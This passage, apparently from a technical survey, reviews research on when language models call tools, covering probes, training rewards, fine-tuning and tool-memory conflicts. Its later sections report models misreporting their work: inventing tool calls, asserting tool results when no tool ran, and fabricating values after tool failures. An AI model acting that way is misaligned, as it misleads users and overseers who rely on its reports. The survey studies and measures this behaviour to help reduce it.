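| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
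| Gemma 3 27B | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Ranking questions by need beat random choice by 0.03 to 0.05 for five of the six models. Mistral never searched when left to choose, so its gain over its own choices came simply from searching. GPT-OSS-120B chose about as well as the estimator with fewer calls, searching on 30% of the questions.

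Ranking problems by need can also lower scores. On the word problems with large numbers, Mistral scored 0.51 when it chose for itself and 0.43 when the estimator assigned the calculator to 40% of the problems. The calculator lowers Mistral's score on these problems, so using it more often lowers the score further, however well the estimator predicts need. Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.16 with the estimator and the same limit, above the 0.12 from its own choices but below the 0.18 it scored with no calculator.

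Predicting utility instead of need brought only small and inconsistent gains in the paper. Need depends on the model and the question, but utility also depends on what the tool will return and how the model will use it, and neither has happened when the model has only read the prompt. For example, GPT-OSS-120B's hidden state for "Sky Blue" could not show that the search results would be about football clubs. Adding a description of the tool to the prompt didn't reliably help. A developer can at least measure average utility on a sample of each type of question and exclude the types where the tool lowers the score.

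### Confidence scores and what each method needs

The simplest alternatives use the model's own output to choose the opening sentence. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* did this with Qwen3-4B's self-assessments. At about 0.76 calls per task, the probe gave 90.4% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for the model's probability of answering "No" when asked whether it could manage without tools, and 85.6% for its probability of starting a call. However, the probe required 900 labelled tasks, which the other two scores don't need.

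MeCo, the method proposed in *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger*, also reads a score from hidden states to guide tool use, without retraining the model. Cheng and colleagues point out that this work gave each question the same label for every model and mostly covered clear cases. Success on such labels shows that hidden states distinguish a request for today's weather from a request to paraphrase a paragraph, but not that they reveal which multiplications a particular model will get wrong.

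| Method | Access to the model | Labels | Evidence on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe&Prefill | Read hidden states, write the start of the reply | Right or wrong without the tool, for this model | AUROC of 0.67 to 0.80 on six search benchmarks without retraining |
| Forcing or masking the call | Read hidden states, control the first token | Ten runs per question, for this model | Tested on new questions of the same kind |
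| Ranking by predicted need | Read hidden states | Scored answers without the tool, for this model | Six sets of questions, with mixed results |
| MeCo | Read hidden states | One label per question for all models | Mostly clear-cut cases |
| Probability of "No" or of a call | Read token probabilities | Only to choose a cutoff | Tested on When2Tool |
| Stated confidence from 0 to 100 | Text only | Only to choose a cutoff | Tested on When2Tool, with many tied scores |

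The same model's AUROC on When2Tool was 0.95, so the figures for the search benchmarks show how much a probe's performance can drop on unfamiliar questions. Retraining on 250 questions from each benchmark raised the AUROC by up to 0.13 on four of the six, left it unchanged on one and lowered it on the other. In another experiment, probes trained on three of the five environments in each category controlled calls about as well as probes trained on all five. But the researchers tested them on all five environments, so most of the test tasks came from environments used in training.

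Ranking also requires having all the questions in advance. A live service could instead set a cutoff that a chosen share of its past questions would have passed, and check regularly that the same share of new questions passes.

Developers who use a model through a commercial service usually can't read its hidden states, so they have to rely on the model's stated confidence, or on token probabilities where the service provides them. With an open-weight model, training a probe takes little compute, and most of the work is producing the labels. A probe works only on the model it was trained on, so a developer who switches to a new version has to run the questions without the tool again and train a new probe.

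## Training a model when to call

Probes, opening sentences and forced tokens correct a model's choices while it runs. The habits they correct come from training, so a developer who can retrain the model can try to change the habits themselves.

### Keeping only the calls that help

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, taught GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. They started from ordinary web text that contained no calls:

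1. **Propose calls.** A prompt with a few worked examples asks the model to add calls to a text. The software picks the positions where the token that opens a call is most probable and samples several calls at each.
2. **Run the calls** and record the results.
3. **Filter them.** Keep a call only if its result makes the following text easier for the model to predict.
4. **Fine-tune the model** on the same text with the remaining calls inserted.

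The filter uses a loss $L_i$, which measures how badly the model predicts the next few tokens after position $i$. A call stays if

$$\min\big(L_i(\text{no call}),\ L_i(\text{call without result})\big) - L_i(\text{call with result}) \ge \tau_f$$

Including the call without its result removes calls that help only because the query hints at the answer.

Suppose a result affects only the next token, which carries a third of the weight. If the result raises the right token's probability from 0.90 to 0.99, the loss falls by $\frac{1}{3}\ln(0.99/0.90)$, or about 0.03. If it raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.90, the loss falls by about 1.27. With a threshold of 1.0, the filter keeps only the second call. It therefore approximately measures tool utility for this model, although it ignores the resources a call uses.

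Schick and colleagues also changed the decoding rule so that the model called a tool whenever the call's opening token was among the ten most likely tokens, rather than only when it was the most likely. On T-REx, a set of statements with a missing fact, the model with greedy decoding called a tool on 40.3% of questions and scored 47.8%, compared with a score of 34.9% when the software blocked all calls. The top-ten rule raised the call rate to 98.1% but the score only to 53.5%.

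Under greedy decoding, the model tended to call the tool on questions it was less likely to answer correctly from memory. It was right on 44.3% of the questions it answered directly, which implies that without a call it would have been right on only about 21% of the others. With the call, it was right on 53% of them. The model was no longer selective under the looser rule, so *Toolformer*'s very high call rates are partly due to the decoding setting.

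Later work on function calling often omits the comparison with what the model can do alone. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* criticises earlier benchmarks for assuming that every task needs a tool, and some training rewards make the same assumption. *MATCH* (2026) compares the model's calls with a reference list and penalises a missing call but not an extra one. In *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an empty prediction receives a reward of zero. Such rewards teach a model to pick the right tool and fill in its inputs, but not to recognise when it needs no tool. *Toolformer*'s data had a milder form of this gap, because the researchers discarded every text in which no call passed the filter.

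### Calls on questions that models can answer alone

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, tested 16 models on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (1,319 grade-school word problems) and AIME (60 competition problems from 2024 and 2025). Each model first answered every problem eight times without tools. A problem counted as simple for that model if at least half the answers were right, and as complex otherwise. The model then answered every problem eight more times with a Python interpreter it could choose to use.

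These are the GSM8K averages for each group of models:

| Group | Calls, simple | Accuracy, simple, without → with tool | Calls, complex | Accuracy, complex, without → with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six frontier models | 0.53 | 93.2% → 86.4% | 0.58 | 16.4% → 46.0% |
| Four models trained by reinforcement learning to use tools | 1.42 | 93.2% → 89.9% | 1.57 | 18.3% → 29.1% |
| Six other open models | 0.86 | 95.8% → 81.3% | 0.93 | 14.1% → 15.6% |

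Averaged over the three groups, the models made 0.93 calls per simple problem, and having the tool available lowered accuracy by 3.29 to 14.48 points. They called it barely more often on complex problems. In a separate test where none of the available tools fitted the request, the top models correctly made no call in 80.2% of cases and the open models in 62.5%.

Two Llama models account for most of the largest loss. Llama-3.2-3B lost 49 points and Llama-3.1-8B lost 28, while the four Qwen models in the same group lost an average of 2.5. Two models did better with the tool on simple problems. SimpleTIR-7B, whose training filtered out attempts containing unproductive turns, gained 7.1 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.9. The Claude result is doubtful because the test classed 959 of the 1,319 problems as complex for Claude but only 227 for Llama-3.2-3B. That suggests a problem with the answer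 format or the grading.

Sorting problems by their scores without the tool also exaggerates the differences. Suppose a model gets a problem right half the time, with or without the tool. If the problem falls in the simple group, its eight answers without the tool will be about 61% right on average, because that group only includes problems with at least four right answers. The tool would then seem to lower the score by 11 points. In the complex group, it would seem to raise the score by 19. This can't explain Gemini 3's 11-point loss, since the model scored 98% on its simple problems without the tool, but it could explain much of the 1.6-point losses of the two Qwen3 models.

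The group trained by reinforcement learning made 65% more calls on simple problems than the other open models. This difference comes from one model, ReTool-32B, which averaged 3.09 calls. The other three models in the group averaged 0.87, almost the same as the open models outside it.

Zeng and colleagues propose that models make unnecessary calls partly because they underestimate how well they can answer without tools. They ran models 1,024 times on each problem without tools to measure how often the answers were right. When tools were available, the models didn't make fewer calls on the problems they got right more often. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it got right more than 90% of the time without tools, yet often made none on problems it nearly always got wrong.

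To test this explanation, the researchers used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred reply in each pair more likely. Each pair answered a GSM8K problem, and the preferred reply made at most one tool call while the other made many. This training cut calls by 22.7% for Qwen3-8B and 82.8% for ReTool-32B, while average accuracy rose by 1 and 3 points respectively. Many of the calls were therefore unnecessary, but the test doesn't show that a mistaken belief caused them, because training a model to prefer fewer calls would probably reduce them whatever their cause.

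### What a reward for correct answers leaves out

The other cause that Zeng and colleagues propose is the training reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts each question several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. The simplest reward pays only for a correct answer:

$$R_{\text{answer}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

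Another version also charges $\lambda$ for each of the $n$ calls:

$$R_{\text{charged}} = R_{\text{answer}} - \lambda n$$

Suppose a model always gets 21 + 59 right, gets 867 × 671 right 40% of the time alone, and gets both right with one calculator call. Its expected rewards are:

| Problem | Answer directly | Call, no charge | Call, charge of 0.05 | Call, charge of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 + 59 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
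| 867 × 671 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.30 |

Without a penalty for calling, the model gets the same reward on 21 + 59 whether it answers directly or calls the calculator, so training doesn't discourage the needless call. With a penalty of 0.05, the reward is highest when the model answers the sum directly and calls the calculator for the multiplication. With a penalty of 0.7, answering the multiplication directly gives a higher expected reward than calling, so training suppresses a call that would have raised accuracy from 40% to 100%. In general, a call increases the expected reward when it raises the chance of a right answer by more than the penalty $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ should equal $c/L$, the threshold in the earlier rule.

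The training algorithm can change how strongly a charge acts. A widely used one, GRPO, scores each attempt against the others at the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation for the group. Suppose eight attempts at 21 + 59 are all correct and four of them include a call. Without a penalty for calling, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing. With a penalty of 0.05, the direct answers score +1 and the attempts with calls score −1. A penalty of 0.7 gives the same scores. So on questions that the model always gets right, a small penalty discourages calls as strongly as a large one, and it is less likely to discourage needed calls on other questions. DAPO, the GRPO variant that Zeng and colleagues used, skips questions on which every attempt is correct, so a developer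 who adds a penalty needs to check that the software keeps those questions.

Zeng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models with the answer-only reward. The 7-billion-parameter model's calls on AIME rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem. Its accuracy on the 2024 problems rose from 10% before any of this training to 40%, so some of the extra calls may have been useful.

They then continued training, but subtracted 0.05 per call from the reward for a correct answer. Averaged over GSM8K and the two years of AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model's calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7 and its accuracy from 51.9% to 50.8%. The 32-billion-parameter model made about 60% fewer calls, and its accuracy rose 0.9 points. This is good evidence that models trained with the answer-only reward were still making many needless calls.

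The evidence is mixed on whether rewarding accuracy makes models call tools more often. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model rewarded only for accuracy stayed near one call per sample. A model first rewarded for using the tools made three to five calls per sample, even though its later training included no bonus for calls. *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), which also studies visual tools, reports that calls fell from about 0.63 per sample to between 0.10 and 0.12 during reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), calls rose from below one to about one per attempt while accuracy on number puzzles improved.

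These differences make sense if a reward based only on the answer favours tool calls only where they help. Zeng and colleagues measured losses from calls on simple problems, so such a reward should discourage calls there. But if most of the training problems are hard, the model may learn to call tools on those and keep calling them on easy ones.

### Charging only for calls the model doesn't need

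A fixed penalty for each tool call also applies to calls the model needs. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that this can discourage tool use on hard questions. Several recent designs therefore make the penalty depend on the question or the task.

*ASTRA* (2026) rewards both completing a job and doing it in few calls. Recall is the share of the job's subtasks that the model solves, and precision is the number it solves divided by the number of calls. The reward is their harmonic mean, F1. For a job with four subtasks:

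| Outcome | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves four with four calls | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solves four with twelve calls | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Solves one with one call | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Rewarding recall alone made the model issue more and more calls until training collapsed. Rewarding precision alone sharply reduced its interactions, while rewarding F1 kept training stable.

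*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) sets a budget for tool calls based on the task's complexity. A task whose reference solution has four calls gets a budget of six, and the model is penalized only for calls beyond that. On examples where it should make no call, the model gets the full reward if it makes none and no reward otherwise. The budget prevents excessive repetition on long tasks, but it is based on a reference solution rather than on what the model being trained can do without tools.

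*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) uses another model, GPT-5 Nano, to judge whether each call was necessary, and deducts 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. A call counts as unnecessary if a competent model could answer without the tool, so a weak model can lose reward for a call that it needs.

Other designs use the trained model's own results. *Learning When Not to Act* compares attempts with and without tools, and penalizes calls beyond the fewest used in any correct attempt. *LightSearcher* (2025) records the fewest searches that have led to a good answer on each question over the course of training. *ToolVision* (2026) adds a bonus for successful tool use, but only on questions that the model rarely gets right without the tool. This restriction matters because, in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), a reward of 0.1 for any correct answer with a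 call increased both helpful and harmful calls.

When training uses the model's own results to judge whether it needs a tool, a lucky guess can make the tool look unnecessary. A model that guesses right a quarter of the time without a tool has a 90% chance of at least one right answer in eight attempts. *Translate-R1* (2026) tests a safeguard that penalizes tool calls only if a set number of attempts without the tool succeed. If that number were six out of eight, the same model would reach it less than 1% of the time.

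### Teaching by example

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example replies, so when the model calls a tool depends on which examples include a call. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, had GPT-4o break questions into steps and mark each step as needing a tool or not. They kept only questions with both kinds of step and added a reason for each choice. They then trained five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to run code, search and ask the user questions. All five learned from GPT-4o's labels, which were not adjusted for what each model could do without a tool.

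On average, tool calls fell by 24% and performance improved by 37%, but the effects varied widely by task. Calls fell by about 65% on mathematics and 40% on questions about changing facts. They rose by about 33% on vague requests, where the model should ask the user for missing details. The 37% is an average of relative gains on five measures, three of them from the vague requests. The average gain on mathematics was 7%, and Mistral-Small's accuracy fell from 76.0% to 69.8%.

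Qian and colleagues also measured the overuse rate, which is the share of all questions for which a model calls a tool even though it can answer without one. On mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B's calls fell from 1.93 to 0.88 per question after training, but its overuse rate barely changed, from 35.6% to 35.2%. The rate counts a question once however many calls the model makes, so training seems mainly to have removed repeated calls.

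Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models*, labelled questions from each model's own ability. They sampled several answers per question without the tool and calculated the share that were right. In their most accurate method overall, questions above a cutoff became examples of answering directly, and the rest became examples of calling. They chose the cutoff to suit the cost of the tool, using

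$$\text{Utility} = \text{accuracy} - \alpha \times \text{share of questions with a call}$$

with $\alpha$ set to 0.2 for a calculator, 0.4 for search and 0.6 for passing the problem to DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. The table gives accuracy and call rate when the model chooses, before and after training. The last column is calculated from the scores for never calling and always calling.

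| Model and task | Before | After | Random calls at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 90.3% (75% calls) | 96.7% (45%) | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual questions | 89.5% (78%) | 91.1% (42%) | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harder mathematics | 73.1% (50%) | 93.1% (56%) | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 95.7% (83%) | 97.6% (38%) | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, factual questions | 90.4% (90%) | 90.7% (59%) | 77% |
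| Qwen2.5-7B, harder mathematics | 77.1% (25%) | 93.9% (29%) | 81% |

The trained models did much better than calling at random, though better direct answers may explain part of the gain. On harder mathematics, they called slightly more often than before training and gained at least 16 points, so training also corrected missed calls. A variant that trains the model to state its confidence lets a developer change the cutoff for calling without retraining, but it takes longer per question.

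The tools in this test were unusually easy to use. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* describes them as oracles that return the correct answer, although Xu and colleagues describe a real retrieval system for the factual questions. When both models always called a tool, they each scored exactly 99.0% on arithmetic and 96.2% on mathematics, as would happen if each answer came straight from the tool.

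*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* got much weaker results from fine-tuning on When2Tool, whose tools require properly formatted inputs. The training examples also depended on whether the model being trained could solve each task without tools. If it could, the example was its direct answer, and if it failed, the example was a full transcript of its attempt with tools.

| Model and training | Accuracy | Calls per task |
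|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, 900 examples | 88.2% → 91.0% | 1.20 → 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 900 examples | 79.5% → 81.7% | 1.65 → 1.68 |
| Qwen3-4B, 900 examples | 89.2% → 91.3% | 0.94 → 0.95 |
| Qwen3-4B, 6,000 examples | 89.2% → 90.0% | 0.94 → 1.00 |
| Qwen3-4B, 6,000 examples, training a small set of added weights | 89.2% → 89.6% | 0.94 → 0.94 |

Accuracy improved in every case, but only Qwen3-1.7B made clearly fewer calls. The training transcripts came from models that already called too much, so they may have taught the models to repeat calls. Xu and colleagues counted only whether a reply contained a call, so they wouldn't have seen such repetition. They also adjusted the proportion of examples with calls, whereas in the When2Tool experiment the labels determined it. When2Tool says its results apply to these training methods and don't rule out better ones.

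### New tools and harder questions

A model may learn which training questions need a tool without learning to judge its own ability. Testing it on harder questions and new tools helps show which of the two it has learned.

| Training | Harder or different questions | Tools in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs (Zeng and colleagues) | Trained on GSM8K, tested on AIME: Qwen3-8B 35.0% → 33.3%, ReTool-32B 43.3% → 48.3% | Same Python interpreter |
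| Charge of 0.05 per call (Zeng and colleagues) | AIME, 7-billion-parameter model: 31.7% → 30.0%, with 63% fewer calls | Same Python interpreter |
| *SMART* | GSM8K and MINTQA, a set of questions on new and obscure facts | Same set of tools |
| Xu and colleagues | New questions of the same kinds | Same tool for each kind |
| Fine-tuning on When2Tool | New tasks from the same 15 environments | Same tools |

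AIME has only 60 problems, so the small drops there could be due to chance. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by 10 points on the 2024 problems and rose by nearly 7 on the 2025 problems.

*SMART* has the clearest results on questions that differ from the training data. On GSM8K, which is easier than its training mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B's calls fell from 2.53 to 0.76 per question with no loss of accuracy, and its overuse rate fell from 66% to 38%. On the difficult questions in MINTQA, calls fell from 4.03 to 1.06 and accuracy rose from 16.5% to 29.9%. However, a model could reach the same call count by searching about once on every question, without judging which questions need a search.

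None of these experiments gave a model a tool that was absent from its training. A model that has learned when to use a Python interpreter may still call a new search engine too often or too rarely, so a developer who adds one needs to measure the model's calls again.

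## Whether the final answer rests on the tool or on memory

A reply that mentions a search or a calculation may not be based on one. The model may call a tool that nobody supplied, or report a tool result when no tool ran. Even after a real call, it may ignore a correct result, or repeat a wrong one when it could have answered correctly from memory.

### Calls to tools that nobody supplied

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests what models do when they have no suitable tool. Each of its 3,652 questions comes with four possible replies: a direct answer, a tool call, a request for missing details, and a statement that the model can't answer. Every question needs live data, a database or something similar, so the direct answer is always made up. For open models, the reply to which the model assigns the highest probability counts as its choice.

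For 258 of the questions, the prompt lists no tools, so a model that chooses the call has invented a tool. Three Llama models did this on 52% to 67% of these questions, three Qwen2.5 models on 21% to 23%, and two xLAM models, trained for tool use, on 9% and 24%. Larger models weren't reliably better. Qwen2.5's 72-billion-parameter model had the same rate as its 3-billion-parameter one.

These rates may not match what the models would do in a product, because the test gives them a finished call to score. Much of a call is easy to predict because it consists of fixed format and details from the question. In a smaller test, three GPT-4 models wrote their own replies and invented calls in 22% to 41% of cases. That test had only 18 questions without tools, so one reply moves the rate by more than 5 points.

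The researchers also trained three versions of each of two models, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. The first version learned from ordinary tool-use examples, and the second from a mix that included When2Call examples. The third was the first version with further training on When2Call pairs of right and wrong replies.

| Model and training | Invented calls | Right type of reply | Right call when a tool fits |
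|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ordinary examples | 16% | 47.8% | 57.9% |
| 4B, with When2Call examples | 4.3% | 67.8% | 51.7% |
| 4B, with When2Call pairs | 1.9% | 69.1% | 54.0% |
| 8B, ordinary examples | 19% | 49.1% | 62.2% |
| 8B, with When2Call examples | 7.0% | 68.2% | 57.5% |
| 8B, with When2Call pairs | 1.2% | 70.0% | 62.5% |

Learning from examples made both models worse at calls they should have made. Learning from pairs reduced invented calls further and harmed the needed calls less, with no harm for the larger model. Mixtral 8x22B wrote both the training and test replies, so the trained models may have gained from familiar phrasing. But they also improved when they wrote their own replies, so phrasing can't explain the whole gain.

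### Results reported without a call

An invented result is harder to notice than an invented call, which fails visibly because the harness has no such tool to run. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, gave 13 models tasks with simulated weather, calendar and medical tools, and counted the runs in which the answer asserted a result even though no tool had returned anything. The rate was 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. The counting rule missed about a third of the cases that an AI judge flagged, so the true rates may be higher.

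Much of this came from the harness. A harness normally stops the model at the end of a call so that it can run the tool. Gurram's harness set no stopping point, and when a reply contained both a call and a final answer, it accepted the answer and never ran the call. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model executed no call. In those runs, the model kept generating after the call and made up the tool's result. Qwen2.5-14B made calls in 61% of runs with this harness and 93.5% with its native call format. A developer who finds invented results should therefore check where generation stops before attributing them to the model.

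Graders can miss invented results too. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% on an automatic check that looked for words from a reference text. The same runs scored 5.6% on a stricter check that compared each answer with the logged calls and the correct tool outputs. Three human annotators had only the reference texts to judge by, and these described the task without giving the answer. The annotators' majority verdict differed from the strict check on 18 runs. The tool outputs supported the strict check in 16 of these and the annotators in none. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool.

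### Claims made when a check was available

A model can also make an unsupported claim without pretending that a tool ran. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, showed models a table of five candidates and asked which one qualified. One relevant field was missing, the prompt said a missing field meant the value was unknown, and a single tool call would have revealed it. Qwen3-32B named a candidate without the evidence in 33 of 512 replies. Gemma 4 31B made the call all 512 times.

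Software can detect such claims without an answer key by trying every value the missing field could have. If the right answer depends on the value, any definite answer given without a tool call is unsupported. In a separate experiment, Qwen3-32B made unsupported claims in 21 of the 64 cases that needed the missing evidence. Ten were wrong and 11 were right by luck. When software detected these claims and supplied the evidence, the model corrected all 10 errors and kept the 11 right answers.

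Bronder then replayed the 33 unsupported replies from the first experiment, each from the point where the model had answered. Adding a tool response that contradicted the claim changed all 33 answers, while adding one with the same format and length but no information changed none. This shows that the content of the result caused the change, rather than the extra turn alone. The tasks were small and artificial, though, and most of the prompts that produced the failure did so on only one of two attempts, so a tester who runs each prompt once will miss many such failures.

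### Tools that run but return nothing usable

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, forced models to call a tool and then returned a result that couldn't answer the question. The questions asked for invented private data, such as the balance of a bank account, so memory couldn't supply the answer either. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an unsupported value or a false reason for declining, with 86 questions for each type of failure:

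| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| An explicit server error | 0% |
| An explicit timeout | 0% |
| "OK", but cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| "OK", but empty | 8.1% |
| "OK", but without the field needed | 14.0% |
| "OK", but outdated or unavailable | 18.6% |
| "OK", but with a garbled value | 23.3% |
| "OK", but with "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% |

The model reported every failure that the tool declared but often missed the ones it had to infer. The rates group replies that repeat "[REDACTED]" as the balance with replies that invent a balance, although an invented balance would mislead a user far more. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports a similar pattern with more realistic faults. Between 6% and 26% of faulty runs ended in a confident fabrication, most often after partial data. Outright denials usually led to an honest report.

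Sethi and colleagues cut dishonest replies from 14.1% to 0.9% by requiring the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer. But every result in this test was unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly. A developer who adopts this instruction should also test it on calls that return usable results. The researchers also suggest, but didn't test, having the harness turn empty or redacted results into explicit errors before the model reads them.

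### When the result contradicts a correct memory

A plausible wrong result is harder to catch, because nothing in it suggests a fault. Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, tested how models handle this with 542 factual questions. The procedure has three steps:

1. Ask the model the question without a tool, tell it to give its best guess, and compare the guess with a verified answer.
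2. Ask again in a prompt that says the model has already called a tool, and show the tool's schema and result. The researchers write the result themselves, using either the verified answer or a plausible wrong one of the same kind.
3. Compare the final answer with the guess, the result and the verified answer.

When asked who played Colonel Potter in the television series "M\*A\*S\*H", the model correctly named Harry Morgan without a tool. When the tool returned McLean Stevenson, who played a different commanding officer, the model named Stevenson.

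The right response depends on both sources. If only the memory is right, the model should keep it, and if only the result is right, the model should follow it. If both are wrong, it should point out the disagreement and decline to answer. These are the rates for four instruction-tuned models, averaged over three wordings of the instructions:

| Model | Kept a right memory against a wrong result | Followed a right result over a wrong memory | Repeated a wrong result when memory was also wrong |
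|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.1% | 93.1% | 78.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2% | 86.3% | 79.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.9% | 86.0% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.5% | 91.8% | 86.0% |

The models mostly followed the tool whether it was right or wrong. A fifth model, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, gave too few usable answers under two of the wordings to average fairly. In a single run, a compressed version of Llama-3.3-70B kept a correct answer from memory 21% of the time when the tool was wrong, and followed a correct tool result 96% of the time. Two annotators read 120 replies that followed a wrong result, and none of the replies warned the user that the result disagreed with the model's memory.

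The test may mix firm knowledge with lucky guesses, because it counts one correct forced guess as a correct memory. Varlamov and colleagues treat their figures for keeping a right answer as upper bounds, since a model in ordinary use could decline to answer. But forced guesses could also lower the figures, because a model may drop a guess more readily than an answer it knows firmly. Repeating the first step ten times, as in the labelling rule described earlier, would separate firm knowledge from lucky guesses. The rates also depend on how the instructions are worded. Rewording them changed how often a model kept a right memory by 7 to 15 points, and Qwen2.5-7B went from the highest rate of the four models to the lowest.

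### Warnings, retraining and retrieved passages

Varlamov and colleagues tried adding one instruction to the prompt after the tool's result. These are the changes for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points:

| Added instruction | Kept a right memory | Followed a right result | Declined after a tool error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool outputs may be wrong or stale, so weigh them against your own knowledge | +13 | −7 | −61 |
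| Trust your own knowledge if you are confident in it | +32 | −9 | −54 |

Both instructions made the model stick with its answer from memory more often, but they also made it reject more correct tool results. A third instruction told the model to state any discrepancy and answer "UNKNOWN" if it couldn't tell whether its memory or the tool was right. With this instruction, the model followed a correct tool result 24% of the time, down from 88%. Four models were tested with the three instructions, and they kept a correct answer from memory more often in 11 of the 12 combinations, but only three of these gains appeared under every wording.

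The behavior in the last column can be useful, because a model that knows the answer can still give it when the tool fails. Llama-3.1-8B answered 162 questions correctly without a tool. It answered only 9% of them correctly when the tool reported that its service was unavailable, and 35% when the tool reported a permission error. A tool that is listed but not used can suppress answers in a similar way.

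Supervised fine-tuning on examples of both kinds of conflict also had mixed effects. Gemma kept a correct answer from memory 17 percentage points more often and followed a correct tool result nearly 6 points more often. Mistral kept a correct answer from memory 42 points more often but followed a correct tool result 28 points less often, so the training mainly taught it to reject tool results.

When the same values appeared as snippets from a document search instead of as tool results, Qwen2.5-7B repeated wrong values 35 points less often and correct ones 25 points less often. For Llama-3.1-8B, the drops were 11 and 12 points, which suggests that it relied less on snippets in general and didn't get better at detecting errors. The other three models showed no clear change. Tests that use retrieved passages may therefore understate how much some models rely on tool results.

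### Conflicts without planted errors

MemToC measures what a model does in a conflict, but not how often conflicts arise. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, looked for conflicts that occur without planted errors. They gave seven models questions from mathematics, science and general-knowledge benchmarks, once with instructions to use only memory and once with instructions to use only tools. If the answers differed, they counted a conflict. The table gives the results as shares of all questions:

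| Model | Conflicts | Only the tool answer right | Only the memory answer right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1% | 7.2% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.3% | 6.2% | 3.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 9.1% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.9% | 8.3% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| Watt 8B | 48.6% | 4.8% | 18.9% | 24.9% |
| QwQ 32B | 75.4% | 5.6% | 33.4% | 36.4% |
| Groq-Llama-3 8B | 83.2% | 1.2% | 38.1% | 44.0% |

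The paper's text gives an average of 49.8%, but the seven rates in its results average 39.9%. Some conflicts may also be ordinary variation, since a model answering from memory alone can give different answers on two runs.

When only one of the two answers was right, it was the tool answer two to three times as often as the memory answer for the first three models. For the other four, the memory answer was right more often. Wrong tool answers can come from a faulty tool or from a model misusing a working one. A tool's own accuracy therefore overstates how reliable its answers are when a particular model uses it.

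When GPT-4o had to reconcile its answer from memory with the tool's answer, it chose wrongly about 42% of the time, whether memory or the tool was right. The models in MemToC favoured the tool much more strongly. This may be because Cheng, Pan and Amiri put both answers in the prompt, while the MemToC prompt contains only the tool's result.

### A calculator with a wrong last digit

A model can sometimes detect a faulty arithmetic result without knowing the right one. *Tools Fail* (2024), which gave models a broken calculator, points out that people know roughly what to expect from a tool. They can tell that 120 × 131 must end in zero before working it out.

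Suppose a calculator returns 581,756 for 867 × 671. This must be wrong, because the result is even and the product of two odd numbers is odd. Checking parity catches five of the nine possible wrong last digits. Multiplying the last digits catches all nine, because the product must end in the last digit of 7 × 1, which is 7.

The table also includes two wrong results that need other checks, one with two digits swapped and one that is ten times too large. The correct product is 581,757.

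| Check | 581,756 | 581,577 | 5,817,570 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must be odd | caught | missed | caught |
| Must end in 7 | caught | missed | caught |
| Must be close to 870 × 670 = 582,900 | missed | missed | caught |
| Must be a multiple of 11, because 671 = 11 × 61 | caught | caught | missed |

A failed check proves that the result is wrong but doesn't give the right one. Calling the same calculator again may only repeat the error, so the model should use a different tool or write out the multiplication. If it can do neither, it should tell the user that the result failed a check.

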